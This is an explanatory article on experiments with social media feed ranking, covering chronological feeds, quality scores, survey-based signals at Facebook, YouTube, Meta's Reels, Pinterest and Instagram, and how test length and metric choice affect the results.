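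The quality scores are most useful for comparing what people saw. On Facebook and Instagram, the chronological groups got a larger share of their views from untrustworthy sources. On Twitter, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher in the chronological group, but these users saw 38% fewer posts, so they saw about a third fewer such posts per day (0.62 × 1.08 = 0.67). On Facebook, the total probably rose. If views fell in line with time, a 70% larger share of 20% fewer views comes to 36% more untrustworthy material. Chronological feeds therefore look worse on all three platforms when judged by share, but better on Twitter when judged by total.

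None of these results measures satisfaction. Twitter research from 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the algorithmic feed, but few people change any default setting, so staying with the feed may not mean they were satisfied with it. The later independent experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed raised engagement but had no detectable effect on wellbeing.

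### Quality scores and the length of a test

A quality score is the same for every viewer. Facebook has used ratings by professional raters, the amount of search traffic a page receives, and how central a website is in the network of links between sites. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice", and YouTube labels videos as authoritative or as sensational tabloid material. Companies have several reasons to use such scores even if they reduce engagement, including pressure from advertisers, regulators and the press. The use of a quality score in a ranking formula is therefore not evidence that users benefit from it.

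Two older experiments give better evidence. Facebook ranked a random group's feed with fewer quality terms than everyone else's. The terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and "ad farms", which are sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. YouTube did the reverse and lowered the scores of videos that it classed as "trashy" or in a tabloid style. In both cases the result changed sign as the test went on:

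| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: fewer quality terms | After one month, more activity on most measures, with views up about 0.4% | After two years, less activity overall |
| YouTube: lower scores for tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time down 0.5% | After three months, watch time recovered and rose above the comparison group's |

Launch tests usually last one or two weeks. In a test that short, Facebook would have concluded that its clickbait filters reduced activity, and YouTube would have dropped a change that later raised watch time.

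A short test can be precise and still mislead. Suppose demoting clickbait immediately cuts watch time by 0.6% because people see fewer tempting thumbnails. Suppose it also makes visits more rewarding, so people come back slightly more often and watch time gains 0.25% a month relative to the comparison group. After two weeks, the test shows a loss of about 0.5%, and doubling the number of users would only make that estimate more precise. The change breaks even after about two and a half months and shows a gain of 0.15% at three months.

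The slow return of disappointed users could explain the Facebook reversal, but the two feeds may also have grown further apart over two years as the company added or improved quality terms that the group never received. Such changes had less time to accumulate in YouTube's three months. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the eventual gain at YouTube or loss at Facebook. Both tests measured activity rather than satisfaction, but they suggest that the trade-off between quality and engagement is partly one between short-term and long-term engagement.

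Platforms can also build a quality score from engagement by considering who engaged as well as how many people did. Suppose two comments each get 100 likes, one entirely from supporters of a single party and the other from supporters of both. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments of the second type tended to be of much higher quality, with less bullying and more helpful language. Twitter's Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, used the same idea to choose among notes that users wrote to correct misleading tweets, and the notes it chose scored higher for helpfulness. Both findings are about comments or notes, so we can't infer from them whether people would prefer a main feed that ranked posts this way.

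### Facebook's predictions of approval and dislike

Direct feedback can produce results sooner. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by each user's predicted answer to "Is this post worth your time?" Views of misinformation fell by 12%.

This result and Cunningham's remark that people often rate misinformation as worth their time can both be true. If 60% of readers approve of the average false post and 75% approve of the average accurate one, most false posts will get good ratings, but ranking by those ratings will still push them down a little. The published figure shows that the feed became more accurate on Facebook's measure, but not whether users were more satisfied with it or came back more often.

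Facebook also tried ranking by predicted dislike. For each negative reaction, users gave about 200 positive ones. To get more data, the company used what it called "lightweight negative feedback", such as a click on the small X in the corner of a post, and trained a model to predict it. According to internal documents from 2022, adding this prediction to the ranking changed several measures:

| Measure | Change |
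|---|---|
| Posts rated worth the user's time | +3.3% |
| Posts that help users understand political issues | +3.9% |
| Posts that lead to useful political discussions | +4.3% |
| Views of "viral inflammatory content" | −8% to −10% |

The first three rows come from surveys, while the ranking used clicks on a button, so Facebook judged the result by a different signal from the one it optimised. A system that merely exploited errors in the dislike model would have been unlikely to do well on the surveys. The test is therefore some of the better evidence that direct feedback can improve users' own assessment of a feed, although the summary gives neither the test's length nor any margins of error. It reports no effect on retention.

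In another analysis, Facebook looked for accounts whose posts drew negative reactions from many kinds of people. Using this as a signal changed answers to questions such as "is this high quality" by more than 2%.

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by predicted survey answers helps to retain users, although some platforms had privately reported a link between these predictions and retention. YouTube and Meta have since published relevant results.

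### YouTube's Learned Ranking Function

YouTube used to combine its predictions of viewers' behaviour with a hand-designed formula, and an automated search tuned its settings. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the small neural network that replaced the formula. YouTube introduced it on the page where people watch videos, then on its home page and in Shorts, its feed of short videos. The network takes in the existing predictions, such as the chance of a click and the likely watch time, and some facts about the viewer and the video. It outputs one score for each video.

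The aim is to maximise the viewer's satisfaction over everything they go on to watch, including videos they find later through another part of YouTube. The system works as follows:

1. It assumes that the viewer looks down the list from the top. At each video they click, give up on the list, or move on to the next one.
2. It estimates the chance of a click, *p*, and the chance that the viewer gives up, *q*.
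3. It estimates how much satisfaction the viewer will accumulate from then on if they click, and how much if they give up. The second amount is not zero, because someone who leaves the list may come back through search or the home page. The difference between the two is the "lift".
4. It sorts the videos by *p*/(*p* + *q*) × lift.

Wu and colleagues prove that this order is the best one for a single objective if viewers behave as the model assumes. An invented pair of videos shows how it differs from multiplying the lift by the chance of a click:

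| | Chance of a click | Chance of giving up | Lift | Click × lift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video 1 | 10% | 10% | 4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Video 2 | 20% | 30% | 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Video 2 gets twice as many clicks as Video 1, but it drives more people away before they reach anything else. The expected lift from the pair is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.00 with Video 2 on top, and 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.04 with Video 1 on top.

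The network trains continuously on the past few days of viewing by users who make up about 1% of traffic. It occasionally puts a random candidate at the top of the list, which produces data on videos it would not otherwise have promoted.

YouTube sets limits for its secondary objectives, those other than satisfaction. For each one, the ranking score must reach a minimum correlation with the objective's actual results on the randomly promoted videos. The software looks for weights that meet these limits while changing the main score as little as possible, and it updates them during training. With the earlier fixed weights, one change to the model's design shifted a secondary objective by 13.15%. With automatic weights, the same change shifted it by 1.46%. Airbnb had also found that its weights no longer suited a retrained model.

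YouTube ran live tests lasting on the order of a week. The results for its main satisfaction metric were:

| Comparison | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| A simplified first version, against the hand-designed formula | +0.21% (0.04% to 0.38%) |
| Adding the chance of giving up on the list | +0.66% (0.60% to 0.72%) |
| Removing the value of what viewers do after giving up | −0.46% (−0.49% to −0.43%) |

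The last row shows a small case of reward hacking. When the system assigned zero value to leaving the list, the satisfaction credited to recommendations on the watch page rose by 0.2%, but total satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. A team that measured only the watch page would have kept the worse version.

Satisfaction improved on YouTube's own measure. It is hard to say what that means for viewers, because Wu and colleagues define the measure only by reference to an earlier YouTube paper. The training reward is similar to that measure, so the tests lack the independent check that made Facebook's dislike experiment persuasive. Wu and colleagues report no effect on retention. "Long-term" describes what the system tries to predict, and a test of about a week can't confirm that viewers were still better off months later.

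### Asking people whether they will return

Meta's researchers approached retention more directly by asking people who had just seen a recommended video how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts of that kind. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues call the answer "retentive relevance" in their peer-reviewed 2026 paper, *Retentive Relevance*. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. Separate groups answered two other questions, about whether the video was worth their time and how well it matched their interests. The survey could appear after any video, including one the person had skipped, which avoids a gap in Kuaishou's survey.

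The researchers then tried to predict who would watch videos on the platform the next day. They began with data on people's past and current behaviour and added one survey answer at a time. The table gives the AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Added to the behavioural data | All users | Users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Likely to return | 0.860 | 0.700 |
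| Worth your time | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Matches your interests | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that it captures an intention that the other questions miss. It may also capture habit. Someone who opens the app every morning could truthfully answer "very likely" after almost any video, and would return whatever the feed contained. The behavioural data from the previous 28 days should account for much of this habit among regular users, but for less of it among people with little history, for whom the answer added most. So the answer could predict very well who will return even if the video has little effect on whether they do.

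A live test can separate the two explanations, since it changes the videos and leaves people's habits alone. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the probability *p* of a favourable answer, leaving out neutral ones. They changed the ranking score in three ways:

- If *p* is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed bonus. At this level, 80% of the model's positive predictions are right.
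- If *p* is below 0.38, the video loses an amount proportional to 0.38 − *p*. Here 60% of the negative predictions are right, so four in ten of these videos would have received a favourable answer.
- Between the two, the score stays the same.

The model's inputs include the platform's existing predictions of likes and other engagement, which limits what the model can add. Bakhshi and colleagues found that the survey answers had little statistical overlap with engagement. That is a good reason to want the answers, but it also makes them harder to predict from engagement.

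The A/B test lasted 14 days:

| Metric | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | 0.004% to 0.056% |
| Communication activity | +0.052% | 0.013% to 0.091% |
| Like rate | +0.169% | 0.069% to 0.269% |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | −0.273% to −0.103% |
| Reported content | −1.36% | −1.47% to −1.25% |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | −1.622% to −1.432% |
| "Not interested" | −2.6% | −3.9% to −1.3% |

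(The paper labels these figures as percentage changes in one place and percentage points in another. A number of sessions isn't a share, so percentages make more sense.)

The new ranking improved retention very slightly, adding about 300 sessions per million, though the true figure could be anywhere from 40 to 560. The sharp contrast with the forecasting result fits the idea that much of a survey answer reflects the person rather than the video, but a weak prediction model and a cautious adjustment to the score could also explain it.

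The fall in complaints is larger and much more certain. Part of it was expected, because the model also used past negative feedback as an input. Still, people complained less without using the service less, which is a good result for a change of this size. There are no reported survey answers from the two groups, so the test doesn't establish that people were more satisfied. The published table includes only significant changes, and time spent is not among them.

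In their October 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues presented the signal as a way to capture long-term user satisfaction. In the peer-reviewed version, they dropped that phrase and stated that next-day returns and a 14-day test do not establish longer-run value to users. That caution is sensible given the reversals at Facebook and YouTube.

### What Meta's Reels figures measure

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a related system for Facebook's short videos. Each day, Meta asks randomly chosen viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" A small model learns to predict the answers, largely from the main ranking model's predictions. Meta modestly raises the scores of videos with a high predicted match and lowers the scores of those with a low one. It also uses the predictions earlier, when it chooses which videos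 to consider for a user.

Meta's post gives a figure of 48.3% for its old method, a set of simple rules, and more than 70% for its new survey model. These are different measures of how well each method guesses people's survey answers, and neither is the share of recommended videos that people find interesting. Social Media Today reported them as a rise in the recommendations' "alignment with true user interests", which Meta's post does not support.

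| Measure | What it means | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Of the videos the method calls a match, the share that viewers agree are a match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Of the videos that viewers call a match, the share the method finds | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | Of all videos, the share the method gets right, whether a match or not | 59.5% | 71.5% |

PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) lists precision and accuracy separately. Precision rose from 48.3% with the old method to 63.2% with the new one, and accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. The old method's 48.3% precision is not directly comparable with the new method's 71.5% accuracy.

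If Meta tested both methods on the same answers, the three measures together also imply that about 393 of every 1,000 surveyed videos were matches. The old rules called 369 videos a match and were right about 178 of them. The survey model called 411 a match and was right about 260. A method that called no video a match would have been right about the other 607, for an accuracy of 61%. The old rules were slightly less accurate than that, so they were a weak baseline for the survey model.

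In a live A/B test with more than 10 million people, the number of high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and the number of low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also says that every use of the model improved its main retention metric, but it gives no figure. The post doesn't give the length of the test or any margins of error. The 5.2% rise in engagement is much larger than the changes of a few tenths of a per cent in the other recent tests, but the results are hard to compare without knowing what Meta counted as engagement.

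The survey ratings are the most useful part because they come from people who experienced the new ranking, not from the model's predictions. But Meta appears to have used the same question to train the model and to judge the result, so people may have seen more videos that matched their interests without being happier with the time they spent. A question about a whole session, or one asked the next day, would have helped show whether they were happier.

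Meta's post reports that ranking by predicted answers to the question about interests raised retention. In the survey by Bakhshi and colleagues, answers to the same question did not significantly improve forecasts of who would return the next day. Both findings can be true, because a signal can be poor at predicting which people will come back and still lead to a feed that brings slightly more of them back. A company therefore can't choose a survey question by its forecasting power alone and has to test each question in the ranking.

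### Pinterest's reasons and Instagram's mixed signals

Pinterest is the other large platform that has spoken publicly about ranking with surveys. Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* explains that the company uses in-app surveys and quality labels assigned mostly by human reviewers. Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, compared pure engagement ranking to a car crash that people can't look away from. He said that the vast majority, if asked afterwards whether they want to see another, will say no.

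That is a good argument for surveying users, but the article reports no change in satisfaction, retention or engagement. In its guide for other companies, Pinterest claims that surveys and quality scores can raise retention beyond what engagement ranking achieves. The passage that Social Media Today quotes from the guide is the same as the summary of the 2024 workshop paper, which Pinterest staff helped to write, so the guide isn't an independent source for the claim.

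Figures from Instagram show why the choice of signal matters. Guo and colleagues looked at people who had added at least one interest to their list of topics. They compared the recommended videos that the system attributed to those interests with the other videos it recommended to the same people.

| Measure | Videos matching a stated interest | Other recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of views with a like | 11.55% | 9.90% |
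| Positive taps on content controls for each negative one | 6.44 | 2.95 |
| Share skipped within three seconds | 1.6 points higher | – |
| Viewing time per video shown | 10% lower | – |

Because this was not an experiment, the two sets of videos may have differed in length, subject and much else, and shorter videos would collect less viewing time however good they were. The videos on stated interests did better on likes and on what people told the system directly, but worse on skips and viewing time. A ranking that gave enough weight to each second watched would therefore show people fewer videos on the subjects they had asked for.
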